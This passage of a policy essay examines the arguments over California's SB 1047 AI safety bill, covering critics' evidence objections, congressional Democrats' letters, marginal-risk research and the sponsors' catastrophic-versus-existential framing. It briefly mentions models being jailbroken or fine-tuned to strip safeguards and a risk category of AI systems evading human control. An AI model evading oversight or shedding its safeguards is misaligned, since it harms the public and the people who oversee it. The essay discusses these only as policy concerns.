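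Other academics asked for evidence in more general terms. Ng wrote of "speculative risks that have little basis in science", crediting the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell with the point. He had already told reporters, in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that the bill regulated hypothetical risks instead of concrete ones. By mid-September, 228 people had signed the Berkeley-led letter, which is only a few sentences long and does not specify what evidence would be enough. Most of the signatories' individual messages to Newsom were about startups and open models. A few addressed the harms, including one in which Kuldeep Dhaka, an independent researcher, objected to laws based on "made up scenarios".

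Fei-Fei Li, also at Stanford, is harder to classify. She used the slogan "science, not science fiction" at a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). But her main criticism of SB 1047, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), did not include the phrase. In it, Li argued that the bill would harm the country's AI industry. She objected to liability, the shutdown requirement and the effect on universities, and complained that the bill left out bias and deepfakes. She also wrote that it would fail to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve", which suggests that she did not consider those issues science fiction.

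### "Nobody can measure them"

Even a critic who thought the harms possible could object that developers had no way to assess them. In the summer of 2024, when the bill still included the perjury penalty, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (Ng, 2024) pointed out that leading researchers are not sure what harms a model might cause or enable, and asked how a team of developers could work it out and swear to the answer. Ramaswamy similarly argued that without standard measures of AI safety, neither the auditor nor the company would know what counted as passing an audit.

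Some critics exaggerated the duty. Midha said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly" serve any of the listed purposes. R Street Institute's early *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse before training. Neither was right, since even the spring version of the bill let developers train models whose dangers they could not rule out. The text Ramaswamy quoted in August also specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

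The August amendments dealt with the worst of the problem by removing the perjury provision and requiring only reasonable care. But Ng worried that a jury might decide years later that a company's precautions had been unreasonable, even if they seemed sensible at the time. Any business that owes a duty of care faces this risk, but most have decades of court decisions and industry standards to guide them, and AI developers had almost none.

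Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in his message to Newsom that companies would stop trying new safety methods if courts judged each company against its rivals, because the safest legal course would be to copy everyone else. This was a reasonable concern, since the final bill did call for that comparison.

The measurement objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that the harms cannot happen. If even leading researchers do not know what a model might enable, nobody knows that it is harmless. This uncertainty is not evidence that the danger is small, but it is a reason for modest legal duties and for paying for better tests.

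### "Regulate uses, not technology"

Ng's best-known argument against the bill, in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), compared AI models to electric motors. A motor is a technology, and it becomes an application when someone puts it into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. Inspectors can check whether a blender is safe, but not by examining its motor. Ng credited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the principle that safety is a property of applications, not of models.

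Many opponents agreed that the bill should regulate how models are used. NetChoice and its co-signers said the bill's "fundamental problem" was that it regulated development instead of misuse. Midha wanted no liability at all for those who build models. Surya Ganguli, another Stanford academic, wrote to Newsom urging him to "regulate use cases."

The principle works well for most uses of AI. A hospital's diagnostic system and a bank's lending system need different rules, and the health and financial regulators who write those rules know their fields. In both cases, a company stands between the toolmaker and the public, like the blender company in Ng's example, and regulators can inspect what it sells. But when someone asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, there may be nobody between the model's developer and the attacker, and the "application" is the crime itself.

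Ramaswamy's answer was that such crimes are already illegal. They are, but governments don't rely only on punishing attackers afterwards. They also regulate some useful materials before anyone misuses them:

- Manufacturers use thiodiglycol as a solvent in inks and dyes, and it is also a direct precursor of mustard gas. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company that makes more than a tonne of it a year must declare this, and larger producers must accept inspections.
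- American shops must keep cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter and limit how much each customer buys, because people can turn the drug into methamphetamine. Nearly all the customers just have a cold.
- American laboratories must register with the government before they may keep dangerous strains of anthrax, even for vaccine research.

The anthrax rule directly counters a16z's argument. Ramaswamy cited section 175 of the federal criminal code, which prohibits biological weapons. Congress evidently thought that ban was not enough, because section 175b makes it a crime merely to possess certain pathogens without the required registration.

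These examples show that the law can sensibly regulate a general-purpose thing, but not that it should regulate AI models. Chemists know exactly how thiodiglycol becomes mustard gas. In 2024 nobody had comparable knowledge about a model trained with 10^26 operations. The rules for chemicals also apply to short lists of substances, while people use a large language model for almost everything. The question is whether such a model is more like a motor, which gives a bomb-maker nothing that he could not buy anywhere, or more like a precursor. That depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, so the argument about uses comes back to the argument about evidence. (A motor would probably have passed the bill's own test, since a bomb-maker can easily replace one motor with another.)

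Ng also noted that there was no known defence against someone fine-tuning an open model to remove its safeguards, and that users could trick closed models into giving harmful answers too. He concluded that no developer could promise safety. But the first fact weakens his case. If nobody can reliably control a model once its weights are public, the decision to release it matters more, because it is the last chance to prevent misuse.

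### Ideology and money

On the podcast, Casado traced the bill to a fear of AI catastrophe that he said came largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about an idealised machine, not any real system. By Casado's account, wealthy donors then paid for a movement to protect humanity from such a machine, and when ChatGPT appeared, people applied the same fears to it. He compared the bill's supporters to "Baptists and bootleggers", an economists' phrase for the alliance between people who want a law on moral grounds and people who profit from it. He thought most of the believers were sincere.

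Some criticism was harsher, including Tan's remark about effective altruists. *Block SB 1047*, a post in the newsletter From the New World, warned that California might fall under the control of "an extreme ideology".

Much of the background is true. According to From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm sponsored the bill, had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder closely tied to effective altruism. Personal contacts also played a part, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, in which a blogger who supported the bill recalls that his former girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator, who a few months later was thinking hard about how he could help.

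But the origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. Bostrom's influence is a good reason to ask whether arguments about an imaginary superintelligence apply to language models. It has little bearing on whether a chatbot can help someone attack a hospital network, and most of the bill's definition covered harms like that.

The critics had a stake in the AI industry. Ramaswamy disclosed that a16z managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies and had more than $35 billion in committed capital. Ng ran AI Fund, which invests in startups. LeCun signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University, without mentioning his role at Meta. Stoica and Zaharia signed as Berkeley professors, and both had co-founded Databricks, which sells AI software. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado told a conference that December, Fortune (2024) reported. He added that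 he should have been one voice in the debate but had ended up driving it.

Some supporters also had commercial ties. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Casado suspected that Anthropic would benefit, because a company that spends heavily on safety could set the standard of care that courts would hold its rivals to.

Hendrycks said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", Goldman reported. If so, their opposition was weak evidence about whether the dangers were real. The same is true of support from a nonprofit whose purpose is to reduce the risks of AI, since that support was just as predictable.

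## The letters from California's congressional Democrats

The California Democrats in Congress who opposed SB 1047 were less predictable critics than the venture capitalists. They belonged to the same party as Wiener and Newsom, said they wanted AI regulation, and praised parts of the bill. Much of their case was about evidence, and readers can check it using the footnotes in their letters.

### Four texts in August

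Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose, wrote first. She was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said she rarely contacted the Legislature about its bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. She urged legislators to put it aside for further study. On the same day, four professors took the opposite side in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), telling Newsom and legislative leaders that they were deeply concerned about the next generation of AI.

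Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, writing that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. He called the remark about speed "somewhat puzzling", since he had published his outline nearly a year earlier and the bill had already been through five committees.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven colleagues (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) wrote to Newsom urging him to veto the bill, although the Legislature had not yet passed it. The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended it heavily that same day. Nancy Pelosi did not sign the letter, but within days she issued her own statement calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (TechCrunch, *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as 'ill-informed'*). On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024)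 told Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, that the amendments had improved the bill but that the Legislature should still reject it.

Members of Congress have no vote on state bills, and the eight admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on one, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story reprinted as Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. There were precedents. In 2013 Lofgren and other California members urged Governor Jerry Brown to sign a bill limiting how far local police could help with deportations, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Congressional representatives urge Brown to sign immigration bill* (2013). But that bill concerned cooperation with federal authorities, so members of Congress had a clear interest in it. SB 1047 was a Democratic senator's bill about private companies, and the eight asked a Democratic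 governor to veto it before the Legislature had finished considering it.

### An immature science

Lofgren's main premise was that the science of AI safety is "still in its infancy". Without standardised evaluations, she argued, a developer could not "confirm with confidence" that a system could cause a critical harm, so the bill would probably fail to protect the public. She added that the guidance the bill required companies to follow, from industry and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did not yet exist.

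She was right that the science of AI safety was unsettled. In December 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute, said policymakers found it hard to recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (2024). Kelly added that users could often get around a model's guard rails easily.

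The claim about NIST was weaker. Wiener pointed out that NIST had published a detailed draft in July on managing the misuse of large models. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the eight members a stronger reply the week after their letter. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi, its vice president for political affairs, called the claim "incorrect on two counts", because the bill did not require companies to follow NIST's guidance and because NIST had already released it. He was right on the first count, since the final text only required developers to consider such guidance. He overstated the second, since the July document was a draft and Wiener had acknowledged that NIST had not issued final guidance.

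The companies' own promises gave Wiener and Gandhi a better argument. The largest developers had already made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and Wiener cited similar commitments made in Seoul. A company that has promised to run such tests can hardly claim that it would be unable to comply with a law requiring them.

This does not fully answer Lofgren, who also doubted that the tests would work. The promises showed that developers could comply with the bill, but not that compliance would make anyone safer. If the tests were poor, a company could run every test it had promised and still miss a dangerous capability, and the public might then trust the model more than it should.

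Wiener also warned that if legislators waited for completely clear standards, they would "never enact any legislation at all". This was a little unfair, because Lofgren had not asked for complete clarity. But she didn't say what evidence or standards would be enough, so further study could go on indefinitely.

### Little evidence of what?

In their letter to Newsom, the congressional Democrats complained that SB 1047 was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", at the expense of addressing present harms such as deepfakes. Lofgren had told Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. She cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with 25 authors, some of whom worked for organisations that publish or host open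 models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

The paper is about the marginal risk of open models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Its authors proposed that anyone studying a kind of misuse should take six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
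4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked against these steps seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. In the biological case, for example, researchers had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but people could also find such information on the internet, so this did not establish that the model added any danger. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was "insufficient" to characterise the marginal risk of open models across several kinds of misuse.

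Lofgren's "little scientific evidence" fairly summarizes that conclusion, though she applied it to advanced models in general and the paper was about open ones. The shortage of evidence does not show that the danger was small. Kapoor and colleagues warned that a study can be incomplete without being wrong. They set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", so the paper does not help judge existential risk, and they acknowledged that their method cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

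They were also considering much smaller models than those SB 1047 covered. They estimated that training Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, would cost about $6 million at cloud prices, or about 6% of the bill's $100 million threshold.

A lack of evidence for a danger counts against it only if someone has looked in a way that would probably have found it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and researchers run a test that never gives a false alarm. If the test catches nine dangerous models out of ten, a clean result should lower the legislator's estimate to about 1 percent. If it catches only two out of ten, the estimate should fall only to about 8 percent. Kapoor and colleagues had in effect reported that most research so far resembled the weaker test.

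The same paper does contain some evidence that particular risks were low. It concludes that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection (using software to find security flaws), because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the models too. It also cites two 2024 studies in which using a language model did not significantly improve people's access to information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Because these studies tested for an effect, their results would have supported Lofgren better than the general complaint about missing research, though they applied only to the models of the time.

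By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk from open models that make fake sexual images of real people. This supported Lofgren's view that some present harms had better evidence behind them. Their policy advice was also close to hers. They wanted governments to fund independent research and to consider further intervention once it showed significant added risk. They warned, as she did, that developers of open models could hardly take responsibility for what other people did with them.

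*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

Wiener relied on expert opinion in his reply to the claim about weapons. He cited press reports in which one expert who had tested a model intensively said such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST had all identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a concern. This evidence gave good reasons to test models, but it did not include a measurement of how much a model helped an attacker.

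Gandhi went further, writing that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". He said AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, but he described no attack. His other example was a version of GPT-4 with "rudimentary web-hacking capabilities", which fall far short of what it would take to cause $500 million in damage. So Lofgren was right that the published evidence was thin, but she had no good evidence that the next generation of models would be safe.

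### The federal report on open models

Lofgren's other main source was a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. She correctly reported its recommendation that the government not restrict open weights for now, but monitor the risks.

She left out some findings that helped Wiener. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. To get better evidence, it recommended encouraging standards and, "if appropriate", compelling audits and disclosures from developers of both closed and open models. SB 1047 would have required audits and disclosures. The report's definition of a dual-use model also included models that could evade human control, carry out powerful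 cyberattacks or help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, which are similar to the dangers in Wiener's bill.

The officials also warned that evidence justifying restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes them as saying that it would be "extremely difficult" to quantify a model's marginal risks and benefits, even with perfect forecasts of its performance. These difficulties are a problem for anyone who wants proof of marginal risk before legislating.

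The report still did not endorse SB 1047. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while NTIA wanted the government to keep only the option of restricting open weights later. It was fair for Lofgren to cite the report against that ban, but less fair to cite it against the bill's audit and disclosure requirements.

### Had researchers debunked emergent abilities?

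On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo added the claim that there was "significant disagreement" within AI safety about the field's scope and definitions. Their main example, in a footnote, was a report that had found "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. They wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked it, and cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 Stanford paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo.

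The footnote conflates "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence," a 2023 report on GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, with the separate topic of emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues studied emergent abilities, particularly the claim that they appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. They did not test GPT-4 or cite the Microsoft report. The Bath study that NetChoice quoted was also about emergent abilities.

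They argued that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number, and larger models are steadily more likely to get each digit right. If each digit is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, the whole answer is correct with probability *p*⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
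|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers will see models go from nearly useless at arithmetic to capable of it within a few sizes, while one who counts wrong digits will see steady improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they gave arithmetic problems to models in the GPT-3 family. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They even made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh enough rule.

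This was strong evidence against several well-known examples of emergence, but "debunked" goes too far. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some reported emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, and that they were not claiming language models cannot have any. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, saying there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

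The result also did little to support the case against SB 1047. The larger models could do the arithmetic, and the dispute was about whether anyone could have predicted this. If abilities improve smoothly, developers have a better chance of predicting dangerous ones, which weakens Lofgren's argument that developers cannot assess their models. Smooth improvement can also have sudden practical effects. Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and an attacker who gets most of them right may still have nothing that works, so an all-or-nothing score may be the more realistic measure for such a task.

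### Controlling the physical tools

Lofgren and Eshoo proposed "federal rules to control physical tools" to deal with the risk that AI would help people make weapons, an argument they said the eight had already made to Newsom. Besides a chatbot's instructions, an attacker needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and federal controls on these apply regardless of which AI model, if any, the attacker uses. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in a footnote that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that there might be better places to intervene later in the process.

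This is a good argument for stronger controls on materials. In 2024, for example, no federal law required every company that makes DNA to order to check whether a customer was asking for part of a dangerous virus. Closing that gap would have reduced the risk from AI and from attackers who don't use it.

Existing controls on materials are a weaker argument against testing models. Lofgren and Eshoo said only that robust controls existed for "many" of the physical threats, and a capable model might help an attacker get around them. Controls on materials would also do little to stop cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which an attacker could carry out with ordinary computers.

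The two members also argued that a California law would have little effect on attackers, because somebody could release a dangerous open model in another state and Californians could download it. Wiener had dealt with much of this on 11 August, when he explained that the bill applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they developed their models. Meta, the best-known American developer of open models, was based in the state. But the objection was sound for foreign developers that a California court could not easily reach, and it became more important after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites R1 as an example of how better reasoning makes misuse more feasible if a model remains easy to jailbreak.

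### What changed by 19 August

Lofgren and Eshoo did not mention Wiener's reply when they wrote to Rivas, but several of the claims he had disputed were gone.

| Lofgren, 7 August | Wiener, 11 August | Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August |
|---|---|---|
| Companies would have to follow guidance that does not exist | NIST has published a detailed draft | Dropped this claim but still called standards "significantly underdeveloped" |
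| The bill is skewed toward existential risk | Existential risk is not its focus | Objected to "speculative misuse" instead |
| There is little evidence about weapons | Experts, AI companies and NIST have raised the risk | Did not discuss his evidence and proposed controls on physical tools |
| "Kill switches" would deter people from building on AI models | Developers need only shut down models in their possession | Dropped the objection |
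| Companies may incorporate elsewhere or withhold models | The bill applies to any company doing business in California | Repeated that development might move elsewhere |

The congressional Democrats credited Wiener with "great improvements" and welcomed the new public reporting requirements. They attached a staff memo on the amendments, but in the letter itself they did not discuss the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, which partly addressed their complaint about immature science.

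In response to the point that only the largest companies would have to comply, Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the few regulated companies might use their influence over regulators to protect their own power. This was their best new argument and a reasonable worry about any law of this kind, though a law that covered more companies would have hurt the startups the members also wanted to protect.

Wiener had also argued that California should act because Congress had not. Lofgren and Eshoo replied that the Science Committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with AI risks as a major focus. They wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption (a federal law overriding a state's), but that the state should defer in this case. They named no federal bill that would require the same tests as SB 1047. Gandhi pointed out that Congress could override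 SB 1047 with its own law, so signing the bill would not have prevented a federal solution.

The members did support two parts of the bill throughout, the CalCompute public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections. Their only reservation about CalCompute was that its funding was unclear. After the veto, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked them to lead on passing whistleblower protections in Congress, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

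### Influence on the veto

The letters did not stop the Legislature. The Assembly passed the bill nine days after Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to its Speaker.

The letters let the bill's opponents quote Democrats with experience of AI policy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, cited Lofgren's letter to Wiener and Khanna's critical statement of 13 August. NetChoice and its allies cited the letter from the eight members when they told Newsom that the harms were "entirely theoretical", a stronger claim than Lofgren's "little scientific evidence".

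KQED reported that the bill's critics in the AI industry had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to their side. Politico suggested that Pelosi had another motive, which was that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied it, saying that her opposition "has nothing to do with elections", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Even if Politico was right, this would not explain why eight other members wrote.

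Newsom certainly knew what they thought. A photograph in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* shows him sitting with Lofgren at the Democratic National Convention a few days after she and her colleagues wrote to him. The article describes the members as part of an "eclectic mix" of critics, alongside Google and Mozilla, that helped to sink the bill. The reporting probably doesn't support a stronger claim about their influence. Their opposition made a veto easier for a Democratic governor to defend, but Newsom was hearing similar arguments from many other people.

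Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that rules on AI risk should be "based on empirical data". But Newsom had also faulted the bill for singling out models by cost and size, an argument that appears in neither her letter to Wiener nor the one to Rivas.

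## Catastrophic, not existential: how the sponsors answered

Wiener answered the charge of science fiction by saying that his bill was about dangers other than AI wiping out humanity. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, sent to Lofgren on 11 August 2024, he complained that some opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" with fears out of the *Terminator* films. Whatever people thought of such risks, he wrote, they were "not the focus of this legislation". He pointed instead to new pathogens and to cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system, harms he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)".

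He was careful not to call existential risk imaginary or to say that the bill would do nothing about it. The bill's definition of critical harm had a minimum size but no maximum, so an event that killed everyone would have qualified.

### The wording from February to August

Wiener's office announced the bill in February as a set of "common-sense safety standards" for the most powerful systems (*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*).

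By May, critics were attacking the bill on social media, and Wiener replied in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that the bill applied only to "concrete and specific risks of catastrophic harm", such as mass casualties from new biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or more than $500 million in damage. To explain marginal risk, he contrasted asking an AI model how to make a bomb, something a search engine can also explain, with using one to design a new biological weapon. He also gave a commercial reason for caution. A single collision had destroyed public trust in the driverless-car company Cruise, and he thought an AI disaster could destroy trust in every AI product.

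Wiener conceded in the letter that no current model could cause such harm, that the next generation probably couldn't either, and that "maybe frontier AI models never will". In that case, he said, developers would have little to do beyond testing. This honest concession makes it hard to call the letter scaremongering. It also meant that Wiener agreed with critics like Casado about the models that existed then.

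On 1 July, Wiener wrote to Y Combinator and a16z. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) is mostly about prison, lawsuits and open models. He mentioned "critical" and "catastrophic" harm but did not name any weapon or type of attack. As evidence that the risks were real, he pointed to Bengio and Hinton, who had urged policymakers to address them. He also noted that neither firm had offered a realistic alternative.

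The sponsors' website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, was more specific. It listed three of the bill's four kinds of critical harm, calling one "autonomous crime", and left out the catch-all. The sponsors agreed with Wiener that current models lacked these capabilities, but thought models trained in the next couple of years might have them.

None of these texts mentions extinction. The disclaimer in the August letter was new, but Wiener had been talking about weapons since his 2023 outline.

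### Borrowed authority

Naming the harms made the supporters' claims easier to check. Researchers can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but they have no test for whether AI will end humanity. The dollar figure also made the danger sound like something an insurer might deal with, though it specified only the size of the harm, not its likelihood.

Wiener relied on other people's judgment of how likely these harms were. He quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, who had told the New York Times that technology companies should not decide "the fate of our national security and maybe the fate of the world". Her remark was about who should decide, not about what the models could do, and it was more apocalyptic than anything Wiener wrote himself.

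He also cited the companies' promises to the White House to test their models. Google, Meta and OpenAI made these promises in July 2023 and later opposed SB 1047. A company looks inconsistent if it dismisses a danger it has promised to test for, but the promise is not evidence that the danger exists.

President Biden's executive order on AI was the other main precedent. Calvin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast on 19 August that the bill tried "to pick up where the Biden executive order left off". He listed the order's three categories of risk as weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that cause havoc on their own and evade human control. Wiener told Lofgren that his bill dealt with the same types of risk as the order, but he gave only weapons and cyberattacks as examples. He left out systems that evade human control, the category closest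 to *Terminator*.

### The professors' letter

Bengio and three other professors answered the phrase "science fiction" more directly. In their letter of 7 August, they wrote that they strongly disagreed with some AI investors' claim that the bill was unnecessary and based on "science fiction scenarios". They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called the risks "probable and significant enough" to require safety tests and thought that some could emerge "within years, rather than decades".

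Their list of dangers was a little wider than Wiener's. It included dangerous weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but they added that the risks would grow as companies built autonomous agents and AI surpassed people in more fields. They also complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops.

Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, were as qualified to judge AI as anyone. (The fourth signatory, Lawrence Lessig, is a Harvard law professor.) But the signatories asked readers to rely on their expertise and offered no measurements. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thought the opposite, so readers could not choose between them on credentials alone.

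The sponsors' better argument did not depend on who was right about the risks. If the dangers were science fiction, they wrote, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, agreed. He wrote in reply to a reader's comment on *In Support of SB 1047* that liability has serious consequences only if the harm occurs.

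This argument is right about liability but not about the rest of the bill. A company would have had to write protocols, run tests and pay auditors whether or not its model was dangerous. Another commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that if the technology turned out to be safe, these would be "a deadweight cost with no benefit". When Calvin made a similar argument on 80,000 Hours, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, told him it seemed dismissive to suggest that the bill would cost nothing if the risks weren't real. He replied that people buy fire insurance without being certain their house will burn down, and he estimated compliance costs at a single-digit percentage of training costs.

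His estimate allows a rough calculation. If compliance costs $5 million for a $100 million model, the precautions pay for themselves by cutting the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point. A smaller cut would be enough if many people might die. So the case for the bill could hold without a high probability of disaster or any threat of extinction, provided the precautions worked. Nobody had measured how much they would reduce the risk.

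### What the committees wrote

Others in Sacramento were less careful than Wiener to avoid the subject of extinction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the hearing on 2 April, described the need for regulation as "especially urgent with regard to the existential risks" that many people saw in AI. It noted that in 2018 the Legislature had endorsed a set of principles that recognised AI's risks as "potentially catastrophic or existential". It also quoted at length from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter's signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

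The staff then cited a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which the Center for AI Safety wrote that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Bengio, Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Chamber of Progress had complained to the committee that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". In April, the committee's staff replied that this contradicted the public statements of industry leaders and leading academics, and again quoted the extinction statement as proof. Wiener avoided citing extinction when he answered the science fiction charge in August.

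It was a weak answer because the signatures proved that well-informed people were worried, but the statement contains no evidence about what any model can do. It also turned out to be a poor predictor of the signatories' views on SB 1047. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill, while OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind, opposed it.

In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection copied the Senate passages on existential risk into their own analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). They went further, concluding that the amended bill was "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of the extinction risk described in the AI employees' letter. Lower on the same page, they described the bill much more modestly, as basic risk assessments plus a ban on using models in extreme cases.

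These passages help explain why Lofgren thought the bill was about existential risk, since the committee's summary could have given any reader that impression. But Wiener did not write the analyses. The statements he supplied for them discussed public safety and national security and did not mention extinction.

One of his sponsors was more closely connected to the subject because its parent organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had published the extinction statement. Critics noticed the connection, and *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, another post in From the New World, quotes the statement to tie SB 1047 to a movement "motivated by doomsday scenarios".

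### Tactics or accuracy?

A suspicious reader could conclude that the supporters feared extinction all along and stopped saying so when it became a liability. Some evidence fits this view. After the veto, the blogger whose former girlfriend had explained AI risk to a state senator described SB 1047 as a bill to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. The sponsors' side had also tested its examples on the public. In May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) asked about AI systems "disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons". Wiener gave Lofgren the same three examples in August.

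This does not prove that a pollster chose Wiener's words. Biological weapons and power cuts are obvious examples, and Biden's order had already covered weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Wiener's own vocabulary also changed very little, so there is hardly any change for a pollster's advice to explain.

The other reading is that he was describing his bill. Nearly every duty in SB 1047 would make sense to a legislator who was certain that AI would never threaten human survival but thought a future model might help someone attack the grid. A legislator who cared only about extinction would find the bill feeble, because it let companies train models of any size and choose their own tests, and its financial penalties would be useless after an extinction.

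Aaronson made the same point from the supporters' side. He wrote that nobody had to be a "Yudkowskyan doomer" to support the bill. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and Aaronson thought such a person might see SB 1047 as "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". In his view, the bill would do the most good if the dangers of AI grew slowly enough for governments to respond step by step. After the August amendments, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* likewise predicted that the bill would mainly make the leading companies write and publish safety plans.

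Both readings are partly right. Fear of extinction moved some of the bill's supporters, though Wiener gave little sign of that in his letters. But he described the bill accurately, and a court would have applied its text, not its supporters' motives.

### The fear of a first step

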